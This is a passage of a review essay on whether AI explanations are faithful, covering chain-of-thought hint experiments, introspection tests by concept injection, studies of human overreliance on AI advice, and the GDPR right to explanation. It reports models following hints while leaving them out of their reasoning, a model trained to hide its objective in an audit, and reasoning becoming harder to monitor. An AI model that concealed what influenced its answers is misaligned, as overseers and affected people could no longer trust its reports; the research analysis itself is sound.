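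Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some of the switches may be noise, though he chose settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

The reasoning of newer models isn't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this had become harder with its model GPT-6 Astra.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The scoring method can matter as much as the model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate is 74.4% with the phrase search alone, 82.6% with the search and the panel, and 69.7% with Sonnet. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models when scored by the search and the panel, but seventh when scored by Sonnet.

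Most of the difficulty comes from reasoning that mentions the hint but not its effect on the answer. A model might write "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argue for C on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as disclosure, but Sonnet often doesn't. In 883 of the professor cases, the search and panel counted the reasoning as disclosure and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only 2.

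Which scorer is better depends on what the reader wants. Any mention of the manager would give an auditor looking for improper influences something to investigate. But reasoning that mentions the manager's view and then attributes the refusal entirely to the applicant's debt would mislead the applicant.

Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so the comparison shows that the scorers disagree but not which of them makes more mistakes. Young recommends reporting the range of rates that several methods produce, and warns against comparing rates from studies that used different scoring methods.

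### Whether leaving out the hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint experiment measures the wrong thing. They first reproduced its discouraging result. With three fairly small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that never mentioned the hint. But a network does many things at once, and any readable account has to omit most of them, so they argue that an explanation without the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They support this with three kinds of evidence.

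They first applied other tests to the failed explanations. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changes. Another trains the model to forget a single step of the reasoning, then checks whether it still gives the same answer. Many of the failed explanations passed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the failed explanations that the forgetting test could assess contained a step that mattered to the answer.

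These tests show that the reasoning affects the answer, but not that it reports what caused the answer. If the manager's line leads the model to write a harsh assessment of the applicant's debts, and the assessment leads to the refusal, deleting the assessment might well change the decision. If so, the assessment would pass the test even though it wouldn't tell the applicant about the manager's influence.

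Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference with the other two hints.

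This is the weakest of their arguments. The measure can't fall as k grows, whatever the model does. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 10% of its responses would score about 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every hint, but they would also produce a nearly flat line for a hint that the model almost never mentions. In any case, the bank would send the applicant only one explanation rather than sixteen.

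Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question x followed by reasoning c. Then

direct effect = p(question with hint, old reasoning) − p(question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question, new reasoning) − p(question, old reasoning),

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. To take some invented numbers, suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In this case, most of the influence passes through the text.

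With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The sizes of the two effects varied a lot. When tags in the question revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the answer was largely fixed before the model wrote reasoning to support it.

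This is good evidence against the view that chains of thought play no part in producing the answer. But it doesn't make them faithful, because a reader would still see an argument distorted by the hint, with no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful, and they don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

They also had trouble with scoring. The language model they used as a judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of those it flagged did mention it. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the explanations mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with their labels more often, about 84% of the time. When they repeated the first two tests on explanations that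 contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

### Harder questions and tests inside the model

Another reason not to generalise from hints is that a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but may need to write out intermediate results to finish a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, according to which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. The hint experiment therefore tests chains of thought where they are probably least reliable. But even on harder questions, some of the text may be padding. The same paper cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

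Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for faithfulness inside the network. They had five models answer questions directly and again after reasoning, and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that were active both times. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Removing them usually made a large difference, while removing random other features made almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the fall, and some of the features that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning. (The result covers only questions where the model gave the same answer both times.)

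In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure how unfaithful a model's stated reasoning is by comparing its steps. For each step, they identify which earlier steps it logically needs, then measure how strongly the model's wording of it depends on all the earlier steps. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of this dependence that the logic doesn't account for. High scores at the final step went with less certain predictions, but unfaithfulness had no consistent link with wrong answers. A bank that checked only whether a model made good lending decisions could therefore miss reasoning that misdescribes how the model reached them.

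### What the model tells the user

A customer may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for hint-related keywords in both the reasoning and the answer. Of 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, 55.4% had these words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both places, 0.5% only in the answer, and 11.8% in neither. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used them in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 answers.

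Young's title overstates this result. The models were instructed to select one answer, not to give their reasons, so a short reply that left out the professor isn't evidence of concealment. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear in thousands of words of reasoning than in a brief answer. Still, a company that shows only the answer hides the reasoning, where most disclosures appear.

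Users can always ask a model for its reasons afterwards. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses. This figure includes cases where the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with the rates above. When then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, the models said in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed them.

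Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them, but the follow-up question can't show that. It came in the next turn of the same conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the original question, even if the hint had played no part in its first answer. Admitting that it noticed a hint is also different from correctly saying that the hint changed its answer.

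When Mehta told the models in advance to look for hints and report them, they did so every time in the main experiment. But they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 control trials that contained none, and the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Both reporting rates may be too high because the scoring program counted words such as "hint", "notice" and "observe" as an acknowledgement. If it also scored the control trials, it would have counted a reply like "I see no hints here" as a false report.

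The counterfactual test is a better check on reasons given afterwards, and GPT-5.2's moral principle about the swerving car failed it.

### Reports on internal states

A model can describe its internal state correctly without examining it. For example, Comsa and Shanahan described a language model that correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model generally reports a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that sees the same instruction and sentence can guess the temperature just as well.

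Anthropic published a stricter test in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words. The model must also register the state before reporting it, rather than just producing a word that the state makes more likely.

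To meet the first two conditions, Lindsey put a known state into a Claude model. For example, he recorded the model's activity as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the "bread" pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word, and then named the concept correctly.

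The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make Opus more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

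In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activity before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's answers about whether it intended an output depend on its earlier activity. It also shows that someone who tampers with that activity can make the model accept a word they inserted as its own.

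Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time, and that they often add details about their supposed experience that nobody can verify. At a success rate of 20%, a model's denial is nearly worthless as evidence. If half the trials contained an injection and the model detected them at that rate with no false alarms, the chance of an injection after a "no" would still be 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%.

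Other researchers have repeated the basic result on open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts, as well as Qwen and OLMo models. With several versions of the question, the Gemma and Qwen models detected a moderate share of injections without false alarms. Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one, before it was trained to be an assistant. OLMo could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

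Training can also hide the ability, because assistants often learn to deny that they have thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's statement that it notices nothing may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to talk more than its internal state.

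Critics mostly accept the finding but object to calling it introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a simple alarm for unusual activity would produce the same result in this test as introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models could tell that something had happened but often made up what it was, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". The study of Gemma likewise found largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and for naming it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual internal change is a form of introspection if the model's report depends on that change, arises internally and doesn't just translate the change into words.

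The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define "introspection". An alarm that alerted the bank to tampering with its model would be useful whether or not it counted as introspection. But it wouldn't explain a refused loan, because that requires the model to identify an ordinary influence, such as debt, when nothing unusual has happened.

Evidence about ordinary states is less encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found that models' statements about whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. It describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed. That seems fair, since the clearest successes involve states that researchers planted.

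### Results that would settle the dispute

People who want outsiders to explain AI models should be willing to compare the outsiders' explanations with the models' own. Researchers could plant known causes of behavior in a set of models, then ask both outside examiners and the models themselves to explain the same cases. If the models named the planted causes as often as the examiners did, with no more false alarms, outsiders would need to examine only a sample of cases. The Anthropic audit came close to this test, but its model had learned to hide its objective, so the failure of the team that could only talk to it is little evidence about ordinary models.

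Supporters of self-explanation would need that result to hold for influences unlike those in the training, and for helpful information as well as misleading hints. People would also need to check the scores, and the test would need control cases with no hint. If the models disclosed influences in this wider test, the low rates from 2025 would look like a fault that developers can fix. If disclosure fell back to its old level outside the training examples, the models would only have learned to mention hints.

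Answering Zaman and Srivastava's question about incomplete explanations requires a different experiment. They say it needs controlled settings in which researchers know how the model reached its answer. If the written reasoning matched that process and only left out the hint, they would be right to call it incomplete, but reasoning that described a different process would be unfaithful.

Esposito doesn't require explanations to match the machine's process, so a missed hint or injection doesn't settle the question for her. But her claim that explanations can give people control is testable. A bank could give some applicants explanations that had passed the counterfactual test and others explanations that were merely plausible, let them act on the advice, and rescore them. If both groups improved their scores equally, accuracy would matter less than most of the field assumes.

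Rohlfing and her colleagues need to know whether explanations stay true over the course of a dialogue. Researchers could check every claim the model makes about a decision, from its first answer to its last simplified version. If later claims were false more often than earlier ones, the dialogue would be making the explanations less accurate.

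## What explanations do to people's understanding and decisions

People can be satisfied with a false explanation, and even an accurate one can fail to improve their performance at a task. If the bank showed its loan officer an explanation next to every score, it could check whether he feels better informed, whether he can predict how the network will score the next applicant, whether he follows the network when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and whether he makes better loans. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, SNAPE-PM's users learned more without feeling better informed.

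### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of an AI system's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting a correct prediction. Reliance is appropriate when a person makes neither mistake.

In an invented example, the loan officer decides 100 applications, and the network's recommendation is right for 80 of them. He either follows each recommendation or does the opposite, so he is correct when he follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

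| What the officer sees | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises his correct decisions from 70 to 76, which would count as a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But it also raises his overreliance from 50% to 80%, and the bank would get 80 decisions right by following the network every time. He is useful only with the explanation that exposes errors, because he and the network then do better together than the network does alone.

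Even these counts can mislead, because an officer who agrees with the network may have made the same decision without it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore favours comparing people's decisions with and without the AI in each case.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first large studies to test separately whether people could predict a model's output and whether they used the model well. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that took a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments,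 and all versions of the model gave the same predictions for ordinary ones, so only the presentation varied.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box. Following the model would have made them more accurate, because in every group people's own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

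The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's formula gave estimates closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made the best estimates, and people who saw the formula did worse than people given a black box. The researchers found both results again when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median.

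The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the last experiment, the difference between the visible formula and the black box nearly disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better when they made their own estimates first.

That version of the experiment measured reliance with a standard formula, the weight of advice:

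|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no meaningful difference between the two-fact formula and the eight-fact black box.

These results give reason to doubt that showing a busy loan officer a model's formula will help the officer notice its mistakes. They don't refute Rudin's case for readable models, which rests partly on what an auditor or a defendant can check with more time.

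### Explanations in a fair contest

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that an explanation could do this just by making people more obedient, as the persuasive one did for the loan officer. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI system that explained itself. The system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have improved by deferring to it more often, even if the explanations didn't help them judge the reviews.

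Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation made no significant difference, and accuracy was 88%.

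That flat result combined two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be wary of the AI.

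The researchers also tried showing people the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the recommendations the AI was unsure of, as intended. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly, evidently because doubting a wrong answer isn't enough when people can't work out the right one.

Two other experiments suggest that people learn little from the content of an explanation. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) gave people a prediction task with photographs of faces and highlighted the parts of each image that supposedly influenced the AI's prediction. Some highlights came from a good model, some from a model that had learned irrelevant patterns, and some were random. Neither the accurate nor the faulty highlights significantly affected people's accuracy, trust or understanding of the model. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165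 people judged an image classifier's answers, some of which came with similar examples as an explanation. The examples made them rate wrong answers as more correct. Their trust in the classifier depended mainly on how many errors they saw.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, an interface could force them to slow down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, showing how similar each would taste and how much it would cut the carbohydrates.

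Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, click a button, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI with explanation after a delay, a click or a first decision | 57% | 27% |

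Slowing people down reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. When the researchers scored the whole decision, including the replacement, the fall in overreliance was smaller and not statistically significant.

Everyone who had the AI's help also had an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 8% shows the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. The higher people rated their trust in the system and their desire to use it, the worse they did on the meals it got wrong, so evaluating explanations by asking people whether they like them can be misleading.

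### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort, and doubted that they are simply too lazy or too trusting. They pointed out that many experiments had used explanations that took about as long to check as doing the task. If the task is to answer a question about a text, and checking the explanation means reading the text, people may as well answer the question themselves or accept the AI's answer.

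A simplified version of the argument is that checking pays if

p × d × v > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, v is the value of avoiding the mistake, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose the network is wrong 20% of the time, a check would catch 80% of its errors, and the loan officer considers a caught error worth 20 minutes of work. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2 minutes to him. He won't spend ten minutes going through the file, but he would spend two minutes on an explanation that let him find the same errors.

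The researchers tested their theory by having 731 people solve mazes that each had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route through the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, where following a line is faster than solving the maze yourself. Further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use, for example by giving the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace for themselves. The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

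The maze is an unusually favourable case, because a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. Most explanations of AI systems don't reveal errors this way. The bank can truthfully tell its loan officer that debt contributed −0.115 to the applicant's score. He can read this in a second, but he can't learn from it whether she would have repaid the loan. Here d is close to zero, so even a faithful explanation that takes no effort to read gives him no way to catch the error. It may still reassure him, because a system that can give reasons looks competent.

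This accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. An explanation improves people's decisions if it makes errors easier to detect, and worsens them if people treat it only as a sign of competence. The scan itself gave the lung specialists an easy and informative way to check the AI, even though the AI explained nothing.

Some researchers do report benefits, as in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). An average over all such studies would mix explanations that expose errors with explanations that hide them. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites a 2022 meta-analysis of explainable AI in decision-making, but it predates the recent experiments on language models.

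### Explanations written by language models

A language model usually adds supporting details to its answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details explanations, though they are closer to justifications, since they give reasons to believe the answer and may not describe how the model reached it. When the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, at least nine took its responses as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

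In the main experiment, 308 people answered yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an imaginary model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and half of them were right. Some responses included an explanation, some links to sources, and some both.

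The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The third shows the share of all questions they got right, which follows from the first two. The last column estimates what that share would be if Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Correct overall | Correct if Theta were 90% right |
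|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people rely on Theta appropriately, making them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit when Theta was wrong.

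But the last column shows why a company might reasonably keep the explanations. If a model is nearly always right, anything that makes people agree with it will improve their average accuracy. The harm comes in the few cases where the model is wrong, because people are now less likely to notice. As models improve, this overreliance will become harder to detect in the averages, but it won't necessarily become less serious for the refused applicant.

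Sources seem to have helped partly because people could check them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to open a source, though, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened one. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, whereas language models sometimes invent links.

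Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that Brazil has more than two thirds of the continent's population, but the figures given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Visible mistakes in the reasoning therefore helped people reject wrong answers, though most still accepted them. Some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves, since each contradictory explanation was tied to a particular question.

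Tania Lombrozo, who co-wrote the study, had found in earlier experiments that people often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. Here, too, people seem to have found the explanations satisfying whether or not the answer was right. Without an explanation or sources, 71.4% wanted to ask a follow-up question after a right answer and 65.3% after a wrong one. With an explanation, only 28.2% and 27.6% did. Esposito's test is whether an explanation helps the listener respond and object, but these explanations made people less likely to want to ask more.

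### Whether conversation helps

People could only read Theta's explanations. If they could question the system, they might discover its mistakes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and a task similar to the bank's. Participants read eleven facts about a loan applicant and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds.

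Some participants explored the advice on a dashboard that offered five kinds of explanation, including Shapley contributions, the smallest change in the application that would reverse the advice, and a tool for rerunning the model on an altered application. Others got the same kinds of explanation in a chat window by choosing questions, such as which features had most influenced the prediction. In another version of the chat, a language model let people type their own questions and get fluent answers.

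The chat window improved people's understanding and trust somewhat compared with the dashboard. But people overrelied on the AI with both, and the language model made this worse. He et al. suspect that exploring the explanations made people think they understood the AI better than they did, an illusion of explanatory depth. Everyone decided before seeing the advice, much as one group in the meal experiment did, so deciding first wasn't enough to prevent overreliance.

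This is a problem for the invented conversation in which the bank's program helped an applicant work out whether to sell her car. She wanted to know what the network would do, which a program can answer correctly by rerunning the network. But the people in this experiment had to judge whether the network was right about somebody else. They can't learn that from a fluent account of the network's behaviour, however many times they ask.

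The newer *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) also compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. Participants used both a conversational assistant and a dashboard to explore a decision tree that predicts heart disease. They saw the two as complementary, and all three participants who were interviewed recommended a tool that combined them. Earlier studies had generally found that non-experts prefer conversation. Preferences are useful for designing a product, but the meal experiment showed that people can prefer a system that leads them into more mistakes.

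### How people read a chain of thought

People may also treat a reasoning model's chain of thought as an explanation. Even if every sentence in it affects what follows, readers need to see which ones matter. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests whether they can.

Researchers took the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems. To test whether one sentence affected a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had mattered. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to pick the only one of the four that had mattered. As a hint, people also saw the beginning of the model's changed sentence.

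People answered questions about the reasoning correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and more time on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. On half the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

One of the published examples shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the model's reasoning reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to write about what it should find first. A reader would naturally pick a different sentence, one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

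The natural answer is more reasonable than the score suggests, because the maths problem itself contains the figure of 60 metres and the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the restatement. The same difficulty arose with the refused loan when either of two causes was enough for a refusal. The test also covers only the next sentence. A model that starts that sentence differently may still reach the same answer by the same arithmetic, so people might be better at identifying what determined the answer than what determined the wording.

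Scores also differed widely between the models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. Something about Qwen's text seems to have led them towards the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning text instead of taking it at face value. An auditor who wants to know whether a remark about an applicant's job affected a refusal should run the counterfactual test on that remark and check whether the decision changes.

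Reasoning text can also be persuasive when it is wrong. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took reasoning from one model or a mixture of several, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave it to five models. On medical calculations, agreement among the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, sometimes on the same wrong answer. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare also rated examples of the reasoning. Their ratings correlated more strongly with how consistently the reasoning led models to the same answer than with how often that answer was correct. This comparison covered only four sources of reasoning, so it is at most weak evidence, but it fits with the experiments on people, in which text that was good at convincing readers did so whether its conclusion was right or wrong.

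### Human explainers against machine explainers

Few studies directly compare explanations from people with explanations from machines. Bansal and colleagues did so using the beer and book reviews. Some participants saw highlights from LIME, the method that fits a simple model around a single case, while others saw the phrase that one of the researchers had picked as most convincing for each answer. People liked the human highlights better. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when the researcher had chosen the phrases, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence. But their decisions were not significantly more accurate with the human highlights than with the machine's.

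The researcher was explaining the review and had no special insight into the AI, so the human highlights were probably more plausible but not more faithful. This is a narrow test of human explanation, because a colleague who knows both the system and the case could do much more than highlight a phrase. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told one group that a human expert had made the price predictions, but this changed only the stated source of the predictions and involved no explanation.

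None of these experiments compares an outside explanation with a model's own account of the same decision, although the choice between them is central to the Bielefeld question. If the bank used a language model to decide on loans, it could test this by giving half its loan officers attributions from an outside program and the other half the model's own reasons. It would include some decisions it knew to be wrong and count how many each group caught.

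## Who must answer for an automated decision

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been average. The explanation is accurate and she understands it, but she still thinks the refusal was wrong. The loan officer says the network decides. The developer says she only built the network and the bank chose the threshold. The bank's managers say the network predicts defaults better than their staff do. All of them may be right, but the applicant still has nobody to argue with.

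### What caused the refusal and what justifies it

In *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2023), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt writes that computer scientists and lawyers often mean different things by an explanation. Computer scientists look for what caused an output, while a court usually wants a justification, meaning the reasons that make a decision lawful.

Hildebrandt imagines a judge who convicts her of murder and explains that his wife has left him, his breakfast was bad and he is tired of listening to defendants like her. This could be a true account of why he convicted her, but a court of appeal would overturn the verdict unless the judge also had valid legal reasons. She uses the example to argue against the claim that machines face a double standard. The law already limits judges to certain kinds of reasons, whatever they are thinking, and she wants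 the same limit for decisions made by machines.

When the bank tells the applicant "your debt lowered your score by 0.13", it states a cause of the refusal. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to say why it is entitled to turn people down because of their debt. It might say that borrowers with similar debts have often defaulted, that it obtained her data lawfully, and that it applies the same threshold to everyone. Hildebrandt notes that a bank has some discretion in lending but must act reasonably, keep its customers informed and obey anti-discrimination law.

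The causes of a decision still matter in law, especially in cases of discrimination. If a network used postcodes and mostly turned down people from one ethnic group, a lawful-sounding reason written afterwards would not make the decision lawful. Evidence of what drove the scores could be the applicant's best means of challenging it. Hildebrandt agrees that an explanation can help people show that a system is biased, much as a defendant can have a biased judge replaced.

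She also wants explanations to cover the choices that developers made before training began. A bank's records don't contain "inability to repay", so the developers need something measurable to stand in for it. They might count anyone who missed three payments as a defaulter, including people who paid late because of a fault in the bank's own computers. People would learn this from a plain description of what the developers counted, but not from an explanation of the network's arithmetic.

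### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In those two cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

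Only the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions an explanation of the individual decision, and lawyers argued for years about whether this created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information the company had given her was false.

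The Vienna court's expert thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check what it told her.

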